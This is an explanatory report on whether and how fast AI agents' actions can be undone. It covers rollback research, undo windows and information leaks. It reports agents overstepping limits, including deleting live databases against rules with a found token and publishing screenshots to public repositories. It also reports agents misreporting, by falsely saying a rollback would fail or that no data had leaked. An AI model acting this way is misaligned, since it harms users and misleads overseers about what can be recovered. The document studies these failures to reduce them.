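The classes distinguish restoration from compensation, but they don't indicate how expensive a repair will be. A compensable action has no exact inverse, yet compensating for it can be free, as when a hotel lets guests cancel without charge. An exact inverse can also be expensive, as with the large database.

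Zhai and colleagues also define a task's *reversibility ratio*, ρ, as the share of its available tools that belong to the first two classes. They infer that an agent that takes n actions should expect at least (1 − ρ) × n of them to have unavoidable costs. But the ratio ignores how often the agent uses each tool. If five of ten tools are compensable or irreversible, the formula predicts at least ten such actions in a run of 20, even if the agent reads 19 files and takes only one such action, sending an email.

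### How far to rewind

When new instructions conflict with something an agent has done, it has to decide how much of its work to undo. Zhai and colleagues propose *earliest-conflict rollback* to keep the combined cost of compensation and abandoned work low. The agent finds the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions and rewinds to the step before it. Suppose the agent has researched venues, drafted a budget and sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asks for an outdoor barbecue instead. It keeps the research and the draft budget, sends a correction to the proposal and plans the rest again.

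They prove that this rule is optimal under three assumptions: only compensable and irreversible actions can conflict with the new instructions, rewinding further never reduces the compensation cost, and rewinding further never reduces the amount of abandoned work. Rewinding to a later point than the rule selects would leave the conflict in place, and rewinding to an earlier one would undo more than necessary.

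However, the proof compares only different points to rewind to. After choosing one, the agent undoes every later action that changed anything, whether or not it conflicts with the new instructions. If it sent the proposal at step 9 and ordered a suitable cake at step 10, it cancels the cake and then has to order it again. Correcting only the proposal would avoid the second order and any cancellation fee. An agent could do this if it had a record of which actions depend on which, like the one in Chang and Geng's system.

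### The StreamBench experiment

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, which simulates three tasks: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. Each takes 12 to 15 steps. Immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, the test program sent an instruction that contradicted it. Another language model then scored the outcome from 1 to 5. The main experiment used DeepSeek-V3 for 1,008 runs, 144 for each method. The table shows averages for five of the methods. Tokens are the units of text that a language model processes.

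| Response to the new instruction | Quality | Steps discarded | Undo and compensation calls | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knows it from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 0 | 77.1 |
| Earliest-conflict rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 136.8 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 | 116.6 |
| Carry on with the new instruction added | 2.78 | 0 | 0 | 137.0 |
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 | 0 | 110.0 |

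Rollback did about as well as restarting and discarded 14.6 times fewer steps, but it used about 17% more tokens. Its advantage over carrying on was largest when the new instruction tightened a requirement, for example by setting a budget limit (2.72 for rollback against 1.92). When the instruction added something, such as inviting another team, carrying on did just as well (3.63 against 3.60 for rollback).

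The rule benefited from the timing of the new instruction, which usually left only one action to undo. In further runs with a scripted stand-in for the language model, Zhai and colleagues delayed the instruction until the agent had taken all its compensable and irreversible actions. Rollback then discarded 2.10 steps and restarting discarded 7.67, a ratio of less than four to one. The quality results also depended on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, rollback scored 2.07, while ignoring the new instruction scored 2.08.

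The headline figure is a poor measure of what repairs would cost outside the computer, because it counts a discarded web search and a cancelled venue as one wasted step each. The number of undo and compensation calls is closer to what a company would care about, and by that measure the advantage over restarting was about four to one.

### Acting now or waiting

The cost of undoing an action also affects whether an agent should take it. Economists use the term *option value* for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. If someone expects to learn more later, an irreversible action has an extra disadvantage, because it takes away the chance to use what they learn. This is true even for a person who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average result. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a classic version of this argument in 1974, as did Claude Henry.

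Suppose that an action gains 20 if it is right and loses 30 if it is wrong, and that the probability of its being wrong is 0.3. The agent could instead wait until it knows which is the case, at a cost of 2, and act only if the action is right. Or it might be able to act now and undo a wrong action for 4, with no other loss. The average results are:

| Choice | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
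| Act now with no undo | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 | 5 |
| Wait and then decide | 0.7 × 20 − 2 | 12 |
| Act now and undo if wrong | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 4 | 12.8 |

Waiting is much better than acting irreversibly, but acting is slightly better still when the action can be undone at low cost. The agent bears the cost of waiting every time, but the cost of undoing only when it is wrong. Waiting and acting reversibly are equally good when 0.3 times the undo cost equals 2, so when the undo cost is about 6.7.

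This suggests one exact definition of "acceptable": the undo cost is low enough that acting now is at least as good as waiting. The limit on that cost rises as mistakes become less likely, reaching 20 when the probability of a mistake falls to 0.1. It also depends on how reliably the undo works. With the original numbers, waiting is better if the undo fails more than about one time in ten and leaves the full loss of 30. Any harm that occurs before the undo also counts towards the limit, so with an undo cost of 4, another 2.7 of losses would reach the original limit.

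People usually set a higher limit on acceptable cost if they decide it after the mistake. By then they can no longer choose to wait, and paying anything up to 30 is better than accepting the loss. Being willing to pay for a repair afterwards therefore does not show that it was reasonable to rely on that repair beforehand.

### Who pays and who decides

The calculation assumes that one decision-maker receives all the gains and bears all the costs. When the office agent cancels a hotel booking by mistake, the company may pay a fee to get the room back, but the traveller also spends an evening on the phone. Suppose that an undo costs the company 4 and other people 5. The company's own cost is well below the limit of 6.7, but the total of 9 is above it. If the company considers only its own costs, it will let the agent act in cases where waiting would be better for everyone taken together.

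Zhai and colleagues' definition of compensation raises the same problem, because a compensated result has to be acceptable under the user's new instructions. Someone who has already turned down other work because of the first proposal has no say in whether a correction is enough. Zhai and colleagues also classify actions as irreversible when compensation is too expensive, so the same action may be compensable for a large company but irreversible for a small one that can't afford the fee.

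Agents often lack the information needed to apply any limit. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi point out that these labels do not directly specify how to reverse a call, who may reverse it, what compensation costs or how long the call can be reversed. Kang and colleagues include a cost for each action in their reversibility score, but inaccurate cost estimates would make the score inaccurate.

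Few studies measure what recovery requires. The survey *Always-On Agents* found that none of the 435 works it covered reported how often recovery from corrupted data succeeded or what it required. *Cordon* (2026), which treats an agent's tool calls as transactions, reports timings from tests without a language model. The rollback operation took only 2.9% of the measured time. Most of the rest went on running the step that failed and checking that the task could continue. The failed step is not really part of the repair, but the check is, so an estimate based on the undo command alone would leave out part of the repair.

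### Many repairs at once

A repair that is practical to make once may not be practical to make a thousand times. Gray noticed this in systems that discarded every unfinished transaction when they restarted. People at their terminals could re-enter 100 transactions, though this was unpleasant, but re-entering 10,000 was not feasible.

Suppose an agent makes 100 bookings with the costs in the earlier example. If its mistakes are unrelated, about 30 bookings will be wrong, and undoing them will cost 120. If the staff can undo 20 bookings a day and the undo window, the period in which a booking can still be reversed, is two days, they have time to undo 40 bookings, so they can undo all 30.

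Now suppose the agent has misread the date format and all 100 bookings are wrong. The staff undo 40 of them for 160, but the other 60 cost 30 each, or 1,800. The total is 1,960, about 16 times as much as before, for just over three times as many mistakes. Shared errors like this are a particular risk with AI agents, because copies of the same model with the same instructions are likely to make the same mistake.

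Errors can also spread through later work. Gray describes an early proposal for a system that would record which transactions had used which data, so that a correction could reach every result that depended on an error. Graham Wood showed that the amount of this dependency information grows exponentially. Finding everything that a wrong figure has affected may therefore take far more work than correcting the figure.

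Limiting how many actions the agent can take before someone checks them can cap the total cost of undoing them. If the company allowed at most 40 unchecked bookings in any two-day period, the staff could undo all of them for 160 even if every one was wrong. The agent would then have to make its 100 bookings in at least three batches.

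## Reversed before harm occurs

A company that can restore a database cheaply may still restore it too late. An action counts as reversed before harm, the strictest sense of "reversible", only if it meets a deadline:

N + D + R < H

The four terms are lengths of time:

- *N*, the time to notice, runs from the action until a person or a monitoring program detects that something is wrong.
- *D*, the time to decide, runs from then until someone with the power to undo the action starts doing so.
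- *R*, the time to repair, runs from the start of the undo until the affected things work again.
- *H*, the time until harm, runs from the action until its effects first hurt somebody.

None of these includes the time needed to retrain the agent, which matters only for its later actions.

Suppose the office agent deletes the customer database at 9:00, and nobody needs the database until a courier collects the day's orders at noon. H is three hours. Staff notice the deletion at 9:20, the IT administrator starts the restore at 10:00, and the database works again at 11:00, in time for the courier. If the administrator is in a meeting until 11:30, the same one-hour restore ends at 12:30 and the orders miss the courier.

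### What makes each stage longer

How soon someone notices a mistake depends on whether it is visible. A missing file goes unnoticed until someone tries to open it, and a wrong price may look as plausible as the right one. Agents can also do a lot before anyone reacts. In the case TechRadar covered in *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, Claude Code allegedly deleted about 466 files per second. At that rate, a user who took ten seconds to stop it would lose more than 4,600 files.

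After someone notices an agent's mistake, they still have to stop the agent, and the amount to repair grows until they do. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* describes how the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab had to scramble to stop an agent that was deleting her emails.

The time to decide is easy to overlook because it involves no technical work on the data. Someone has to find out what the agent did, whether it can be undone and who has the authority to undo it. They may also have to check whether restoring an old copy would erase later work. The time to repair depends on the amount of data, the condition of the backup and how many other repairs are waiting.

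The time until harm depends mostly on when people next rely on what the agent changed. It can differ from person to person, so a repair may come in time for the accounts department but too late for a customer.

All four times vary, so averages can mislead. If staff correct nine in ten of an agent's mistakes within ten minutes but find the rest only after a 60-hour weekend, the average correction time is about six hours. That average is well under a 12-hour deadline, but one mistake in ten is still corrected too late.

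### Harm in the meantime

Restoring something does not erase the loss that people suffered while they were without it. If the harm builds up at a steady rate h once it has begun, the total by the time the repair is finished is:

interim harm = h × (N + D + R − H), or zero if the repair finishes before H

Suppose 40 customers an hour phone the company about their orders, starting when the database is deleted. H is then zero. If the database comes back after two hours, staff have turned away 80 callers. The restored database contains all their orders, but the callers have still wasted their time.

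Other harm happens all at once. If the courier leaves at noon, a restore that finishes at 12:05 helps that day's orders no more than one that finishes at 16:00. With the phone calls, each hour saved spares another 40 people, so a fast repair is useful even when it is too late to prevent all harm.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. An AI agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave a detailed account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

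The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test version of the software that customers don't use. Its login details didn't match, and it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It found a token, a digital key for giving Railway commands, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. The volume turned out to hold the live database.

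| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The agent deletes the live database and the backups stored in the same volume. This takes nine seconds. |
| Within ten minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and a colleague in public posts on X. |
| Saturday morning | People arrive to collect rental cars, and the businesses have no record of who they are. |
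| Saturday | Crane spends the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. PocketOS restores a three-month-old backup, which leaves large gaps. |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still cannot tell Crane whether it can recover the data. |
| Sunday 26 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data. |
| Tuesday 28 April | Railway publishes its own account and says that it has changed how deletion works. |

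Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News, dates the announcement to Sunday, but Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, dates it to Monday. Cooper told ABC News that Railway restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane.

Railway still had the data. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer asks for them. The agent's command had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. The recovery was apparently complete, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

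The deletion was therefore reversible in principle, but it is harder to judge whether it was reversible at an acceptable cost. Recovering the company's records took only half an hour of the provider's time, but PocketOS could not have counted on that beforehand. The definition requires a known and bounded cost, and for more than 30 hours, nobody could tell Crane what recovery would take or whether it was possible at all.

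Railway did not reverse the deletion before it caused harm. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes (N) and the repair took about 30 (R), for a total of roughly 40 minutes. The first harm that Crane describes came on Saturday morning, probably more than 12 hours after the deletion. The repair could have been finished by then, but the delay before it started (D) was too long. Crane's post quotes a reply from Cooper on X, yet Crane later told ABC News that Cooper had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Whatever the reason for this mismatch, the repair started because of direct contact rather than the public posts.

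PocketOS needed an undo command it could use itself, or a provider that could promptly say what was recoverable. Faster computers would have made little difference. Crane asks providers to publish how long recovery will take, which would help customers estimate D and R before they give an agent access.

Recovering the records could not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental businesses. The recovered records may also have had to be merged with any bookings that staff had entered in the old copy over the weekend. Crane, writing before the recovery, expected mismatches between billing and customer records to take weeks to clear up.

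### The lost television edit

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. The newspaper *Aftonbladet* blamed an AI agent that the production company, Mastiff, had given access to its server. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) notes that this claim rests on unnamed sources. TV4 denies it, and *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster's investigation found human error caused the deletion and no AI was involved. The case is therefore poor evidence about how agents behave, but it shows how a recovery can fail.

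Prada (2026) reports in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* that the loss came about five weeks before the premiere planned for 22 November, and that no usable backup existed. The raw footage survived, so editors could re-edit the whole season. *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026), citing *Aftonbladet*, puts the loss at hundreds of days of work. TV4 postponed the premiere to 2027.

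Unless some other record of the cuts survives, nobody can restore the original edit exactly, so in that respect the deletion is irreversible even in principle. A new edit could be an accepted equivalent. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said that losing the edit was "no problem" apart from the lost time, so TV4 seems to find the loss bearable. But the new edit could not be ready for the premiere, because R would have been longer than the five weeks available even if someone had noticed the deletion and ordered a new edit immediately.

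PocketOS's repair was quick but started too late. TV4's repair would have been too slow even if it had started immediately, so better monitoring would not have saved the premiere. A working backup would have, and TV4 attributes the loss partly to a backup that failed. A company that never tests its backups can't estimate R reliably.

A copy on a separate service worked much better for William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, published in November 2026, reports that Claude deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes, which he later recovered through Dropbox, an online storage service. If he did not need the notes in the meantime, the deletion was reversed before it caused harm.

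### The Replit agent's wrong advice

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a programming agent made by Replit. The agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work.

It was wrong. Vanlightly, who writes about software, says that Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and got the data back. The news site The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covers database changes.

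The deletion was reversible in principle, and the repair seems to have taken little effort. But if Lemkin had believed the agent's bad advice, D would have continued until Replit discarded the saved copy, and the deletion could have become permanent. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing better now, he "would have challenged that". Users should check the provider's documentation or ask its staff, since an agent can be wrong in either direction about whether its action is reversible. Wrongly promising a rollback may be even more dangerous, because it can persuade someone to approve a deletion.

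Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with several changes. Separating test databases from live ones makes this kind of deletion less likely, and improving the rollback system makes repair easier. A planning-only mode lets users discuss changes with the agent without letting it make any.

### Ways to delay an effect

Software designers can build in an undo window. To reverse an action before it causes harm, someone has to start the undo before the window closes and finish it before the harm occurs. A long window does not guarantee this. If the window lasts 48 hours but people need the data after 12, a repair at hour 40 is still possible but too late to prevent the harm.

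*Soft deletion* marks data as deleted but keeps it for a set period. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. The agent used an older route through Railway's API (the interface for commands from other programs), which deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API, and it also delays the deletion of backups.

Soft deletion mainly helps by shortening D and R. With an undo button, Crane could have started the repair within minutes, without waiting for Railway to investigate. Soft deletion does not necessarily postpone harm, because an application may lose access to its data as soon as someone marks the data as deleted.

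With *delayed sending*, the mail program holds each message for a set time d, such as ten minutes, during which the sender can delete it. This postpones any harm by d, so the condition becomes N + D + R < H + d. The drawback is that correct emails also arrive late.

Changes to software can wait in the same way. Railway lets users collect proposed changes to a project, compare them with the current version and discard any they don't want. Nothing takes effect until the user deploys the changes, so someone can catch a mistake first, provided that the agent cannot deploy them itself.

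In a *staged release*, a developer gives a change to a small group first and extends it to everyone else if nothing goes wrong. If a faulty update goes first to 1% of 100,000 users, it can affect those 1,000, but the developer has time to withdraw it before it reaches the other 99,000.

Stock exchanges can *cancel erroneous trades* if the price was clearly wrong and one of the parties asks in time. The shares and money usually change hands a day or two after the trade, so an exchange can often cancel it before then. But other people may already have acted on the trade. Suppose an agent sells 1,000 shares at $1 each when they are worth $100, and the buyer promptly resells them at $60. If the exchange cancels only the first sale, the buyer still has to deliver 1,000 shares. Buying them at $100 each costs $100,000 and the resale brings in only $60,000, so the cancellation shifts part of the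 harm to the buyer, who loses $40,000.

### When the window fails

An undo window helps only if someone notices the mistake before it closes. If an agent deletes a volume at 17:00 on a Friday, a 48-hour window closes at 17:00 on Sunday. Staff who return at 9:00 on Monday find the deletion 64 hours after it happened, when it is already permanent. The provider could keep the data for a week, or send an alert to a person on duty and not just to the agent's own inbox.

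A window for undoing an action also can't prevent harm that is immediate. If an agent switches off an online shop's payment system during a sale, the shop loses customers from the first minute, so even a perfect undo command can only limit the loss. For such actions, the check has to come before the action takes effect, through either a delay or approval by someone other than the agent.

Tests can have immediate effects too. In August 2026, *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* (Tom's Hardware) described a script that Claude had written to delete other agents' temporary files. The developer, Sebastien Guillemot, had rejected a version that delayed deleting files still in use, because the code was too complicated. While testing the script, Claude deleted 700 GB of Guillemot's data, including a week's work. The rejected delay covered only temporary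 folders, so it might not have prevented the loss. Running the test on a disposable copy would have protected the originals.

The agent may also be able to eliminate the period in which its action can be undone. At PocketOS, the agent's command bypassed the 48-hour delay and also removed the volume's backups. An agent asked to free up disk space could have a similar effect by emptying the recycle bin, and each deletion would look like part of the task.

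Crane and Railway disagree about how much customers could have done to prevent this. Crane says that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens restricted to a single project, but concedes that its website did not make this option obvious. On either account, the agent's token could destroy both the data and the ordinary means of recovering it.

Written instructions did not protect the window either. Cursor's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but it ran one anyway. Crane concludes that the services that carry out commands have to enforce such limits. A provider can do this by applying the delay to every route and requiring a separate credential to end it early. The customer then has to keep that credential off any machine the agent can search.

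Abdelwahab gives another reason not to let the agent handle recovery. A person who notices their own mistake will usually stop and ask for help, whereas an agent tends to carry on and can make things worse while trying to fix the error. For example, if the office agent deletes the database and then fills the disk with new files, it may overwrite data that a specialist could have recovered.

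## Disclosed information

Although a company can restore a deleted database from a backup, it cannot make a client forget a price list the client has seen. Waghmare and Sufi's rating scheme therefore allows a company to lower the rating of a file edit if it saves a copy first, but never to lower the rating of a disclosure.

The argument that nobody can undo a disclosure has three premises:

1. Anyone who receives information can copy it.
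2. The sender cannot verify that every copy is gone.
3. The harm comes from somebody's knowing the information, whoever holds the file.

Unlike a borrower who returns a drill, a client who returns a price list may still have a copy or remember the prices. Because copying is easy and deletion cannot be verified, the sender cannot be sure that a disclosure has been reversed, although a client who claims to have deleted the email unread may be telling the truth. Once the client knows the prices, the sender cannot reverse the disclosure, because no action by the sender can make the client forget them.

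### Exceptions to the argument

If an agent emails a price list to the wrong client, removing the message before the client opens it would effectively undo the disclosure, because the client hasn't yet seen or copied the prices. Some mail programs have a recall command for this, but Microsoft's Outlook can recall a message only if the sender and recipient belong to the same organisation, so it couldn't recall this one.

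A link is easier to take back than an attachment. If the office agent emails a link to a file on the company's own drive, the manager can disable the link and check the access log to see whether anyone had already opened the file. If nobody had, the prices are still secret. The log cannot show whether someone who opened the file photographed the screen.

Deletion is harder to verify when there are more recipients. Suppose that each recipient has a 95% chance of deleting every copy when the sender asks, independently of the others. With 50 recipients, the chance that no copy survives is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. A company has a better chance of removing every copy when a leak is among its own staff, because its IT administrator can search the company's mailboxes and drives.

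Sometimes the sender doesn't need to verify anything, because the recipient has good reasons not to misuse the information. A doctor who receives another doctor's patient file by mistake has a professional duty to keep it confidential, and a client who has signed a confidentiality agreement risks a lawsuit. But this works only if misuse would be discovered, and a client who uses the price list to judge the lowest price the company would accept would be hard to catch.

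The claim that harm comes from knowing also has exceptions. A password is harmless once it no longer opens anything, and last year's prices may interest nobody. Who holds the file can also matter, because people forget details and a document is evidence. A client who read 500 prices may remember four of them, and a journalist who has returned a leaked memo can describe it but no longer prove what it said. In these cases, getting the file back reduces the harm, even though it doesn't erase what people remember.

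The claim is strongest when the harm is that other people know the information. An employee whose colleagues learn of a psychiatric diagnosis may feel exposed even if none of them ever mentions it.

### What can be done about different kinds of information

Most remedies make the information less useful or limit what people may do with it. How well this works depends on what leaked:

| Information | Possible remedy | What remains |
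|---|---|---|
| Passwords and access keys | Replace them | Whatever someone read or changed before the replacement |
| Unannounced plans | Announce early, change the plan or wait until it is public anyway | Any head start that a competitor gained |
| Medical records | Remove public copies, restrict the recipients and compensate the patient | People who know |
| Biometric data, such as fingerprints | Stop accepting them as proof of identity | A fingerprint that the person cannot change and that other systems may still accept |
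| Hazardous knowledge | Control the materials needed to use it and build defences | Anyone who can still use it or pass it on |

Credentials are the easiest disclosed information to deal with. A new password takes little effort to create and works as well as the old one, although the old one stays exposed. If nobody has used the old password, replacing it prevents harm. The difficulty is noticing the leak. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that an employee of the AI company xAI had published a private key on the code-sharing site GitHub. For two months, anyone who found the key could have used it to query private language models, some apparently built to work with internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter/X. Cancelling a key stops further queries but cannot take back answers someone has already received.

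Unannounced plans lose their value as secrets on a date the company can often predict. If an agent leaks a design to a competitor six weeks before launch, the competitor learns of it at most six weeks before the public does. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) calls the risk of strengthening a rival this way a competitiveness hazard and notes that it can arise without anyone intending harm.

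Unlike a password, biometric data cannot be reset after a leak. Some systems reduce this problem by storing a scrambled version of each fingerprint, which they can replace with a differently scrambled one if it leaks. This helps if a thief took the stored version, but not if the thief has a clear image of the finger.

Hazardous knowledge is the worst case. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The blueprint of a nuclear weapon is an example of what he calls a data hazard. A general idea can also be dangerous without the details, because demonstrating that a bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will succeed in building one. Deleting the blueprint would not undo the demonstration. Restricting known recipients also does little, since one person who ignores the restriction may be enough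 to cause a disaster.

Trying to suppress information can also make a leak worse. Bostrom points out that someone who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. Drawing attention to information can make it more dangerous even if it is already published, because an adversary then has fewer possibilities to search through. A company that writes urgently to every possible recipient of a leaked file may alert some of them to its value.

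### What the law can require

US courts have detailed rules for documents that one side in a lawsuit gives the other by mistake. Before a trial, each side has to hand over relevant evidence in a process called discovery. It may withhold privileged documents, such as confidential letters to its lawyer, but disclosing one can waive the privilege, meaning that the protection is lost.

Congress's *Public Law 110–322* (2008) added Rule 502 to the Federal Rules of Evidence to limit such losses. Under part (b), a disclosure in a federal case or to a federal agency does not waive the privilege if it was inadvertent, the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it, and the holder promptly took reasonable steps to correct it (Elias, Muller and colleagues, *Article V. Privileges (Rules 501-502)*, 2026). A company that let an agent send out files with no checks might struggle to show that it had taken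 reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure.

Part (b)(5)(B) of *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, from the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, requires the recipient to promptly return, set aside or destroy a document and any copies once the sender claims it is privileged. Until the claim is resolved, the recipient must not use or disclose the information. A recipient who has already passed it on must take reasonable steps to get it back. A recipient who disputes the claim can give the document to the judge under seal.

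A court can keep the document out of evidence, which is often what matters most, but the opposing lawyers still know what they read. If the document revealed a weakness in the disclosing side's case, they may ask better questions at trial, and it would be hard to prove where the questions came from.

Under Rule 502, an agreement between the two sides about the effect of a disclosure binds only them, but a federal court's order can preserve the privilege in other federal and state cases. Neither rule would help the office manager whose agent emailed a price list to a client in the ordinary course of business. The company would have to rely on a contract or on the general law of confidential information.

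An injunction, a court order forbidding an action, is most useful before publication. In the 1980s the British government tried to stop newspapers from printing material from *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of former intelligence officer Peter Wright. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused a permanent injunction in 1988, largely because the book was already on sale abroad and its contents were no longer secret. Bostrom adds that the attempted ban had helped turn a rather dull book into a bestseller. US courts are even more reluctant to forbid publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers continue publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

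Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. If an organisation has made the data public and has to erase them, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform others who are processing the data that the person wants links and copies erased too. Article 17(2) does not require the organisation to guarantee that every copy is erased, and the organisation may not know who has copies.

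### Disclosure by reading

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) groups the failures it found into five categories, though it notes that there is no settled list of the ways agents leak data. One category is mistakes about the audience, such as choosing the wrong recipient or exposing internal material to the public. Another is including more data than the task needs. If the office agent had sent only the ten prices the intended client asked about, the wrong client would have learned ten prices instead of 500.

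Agents can disclose information even while they appear only to be reading. To open a web page, an agent sends the site a request containing the page's address, which may include search terms or other data. The site's owner can log these requests. If an agent searches the web for a customer's name together with an illness, the search company receives both, and clearing the agent's history does not affect any log the company keeps.

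*MosaicLeaks* (2026) examines how several web searches can together reveal a fact that none of them contains alone. A language model plays an outside observer who sees only the text of a research agent's searches and must infer private facts about a company. In one illustration, the agent searches for Acme Health's patient satisfaction rate in the second quarter of 2024, then for a healthcare benchmark using the figure "87% patient satisfaction". The observer can infer that Acme's rate was 87%. A filter that checked each search separately could miss this, because the first search contains no figure and the second doesn't name the company.

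An agent can reveal private information even by its choice of which page to open. *AgentTell* (2026) tested agents that browse the web on a user's behalf and hold private facts about that user. In one test, Claude opened a website's guide for Premium subscribers and then assured the user that it had not shared the name of their plan. The site's access log recorded the request for the Premium guide, so anyone with the log could tell which plan the user had.

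In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions with a leak, agents explicitly assured users that they had disclosed no personal details or account information, and all six models tested did this. Such an assurance delays any remedy, because the user has no reason to look for a leak. The agents protected some facts better than others. On *AgentTell*'s leakage scale, personal attributes, account settings and connections to particular items scored between 72.8 and 95.6, while the names of services where the user had an account scored between 2.6 and 13.9. In one case Claude declined to import health records because this would have revealed another account, and entered the information manually instead. Agents may recognise a disclosure more easily when the task involves connecting two accounts than when it involves opening a page.

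Labelling tools as "read-only" therefore gives incomplete protection. A web search can disclose information to somebody else even if it changes nothing that the agent can see. Under Waghmare and Sufi's approval rule, once an agent has read data in a session, any later call that could carry data outward counts as irreversible unless every destination is on an approved list. This treatment of web reads explains all the extra attack actions that the rule caught in their replay of recorded runs.

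### The PixelLeak screenshots

In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported that programming agents had published on GitHub more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. Glow sells security products, so it has an interest in publicising such leaks, but it reproduced the behaviour in its own laboratory.

*AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) describes agents that developers had asked to change the appearance of some software and attach screenshots so that colleagues could check the result. GitHub's tool for attaching images to a proposed change works only in a web browser, but programming agents usually work through text commands, so some agents put the images in a public repository, a project folder that anyone can open.

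Glow reproduced the problem with Claude Code, running Opus 5, on a version of Minesweeper. The agent reasoned that GitHub would not show reviewers images stored in the private project, and it believed it should not add extra files to that project. It therefore created a public repository for the images, without considering who else could see it. The images in this test showed only a game. An agent at a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees used the same workaround and published billing records for a utility company.

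Agents at one software vendor began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen had saved the method as a skill, a set of reusable instructions, to apply to every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with descriptions of features that were weeks or months from release. Glow began contacting affected organisations on 9 September. By then, any images from early July that were still online had been public for about two months. Some of the features may have launched in the meantime, which would have made their screenshots harmless.

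In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames. To have the images deleted, the company had to find and ask the employee, who might have left. Security staff could also miss the images, because files attached to a software release do not appear in the repository's ordinary file listing, and many scanners search text but not pictures.

Glow advises companies to remove the images everywhere, ask anyone with a copy to do the same, and replace any credentials that are legible in them. Replacing a credential works whether or not those people cooperate. There is no such remedy for the billing records. Since anyone could have downloaded them, the company cannot make a complete list of people to ask for their deletion.

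### When the recipient is an AI system

An AI system can also receive disclosed information. Suppose that the office agent pastes the price list into a chatbot whose provider trains its models on conversations. Until training starts, the provider can delete the list like any other stored record. After training, the list may have influenced the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and the provider cannot remove that influence by deleting a separate record. The model may not have memorised a list that appeared only once in its training data, but the company cannot easily check.

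Retraining the model from scratch without the list would remove its influence, but this usually takes too much computation to justify for one document. Machine unlearning takes less, because it adjusts the existing model to behave as if it had never been trained on particular data. Researchers often test it with TOFU, a collection of biographies of invented authors. They train a model to memorise the biographies, apply an unlearning method, and check whether the model can still answer questions about them. Because the authors are invented, the model's other training data contains nothing about them.

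A good score on these questions can be misleading. According to *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), a model that seems to have forgotten something may still reveal it when a user rephrases the question or asks the model to play a role. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) lists other studies in which researchers recovered information by translating the question into another language. Any chatbot user could try these methods.

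Further training can also bring the information back. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), supposedly forgotten information returned after only a few steps of additional training. Some of these experiments are less worrying because they retrain the model on part of the deleted data, which an outsider might not have. But *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which data only related to the deleted data were enough. *KUDA* (2026) describes recovery without any deleted data, either by training the model further on information it was supposed to keep or by storing its parameters with less precision, a common way of saving memory. It concludes that existing methods tend to obscure knowledge instead of removing it.

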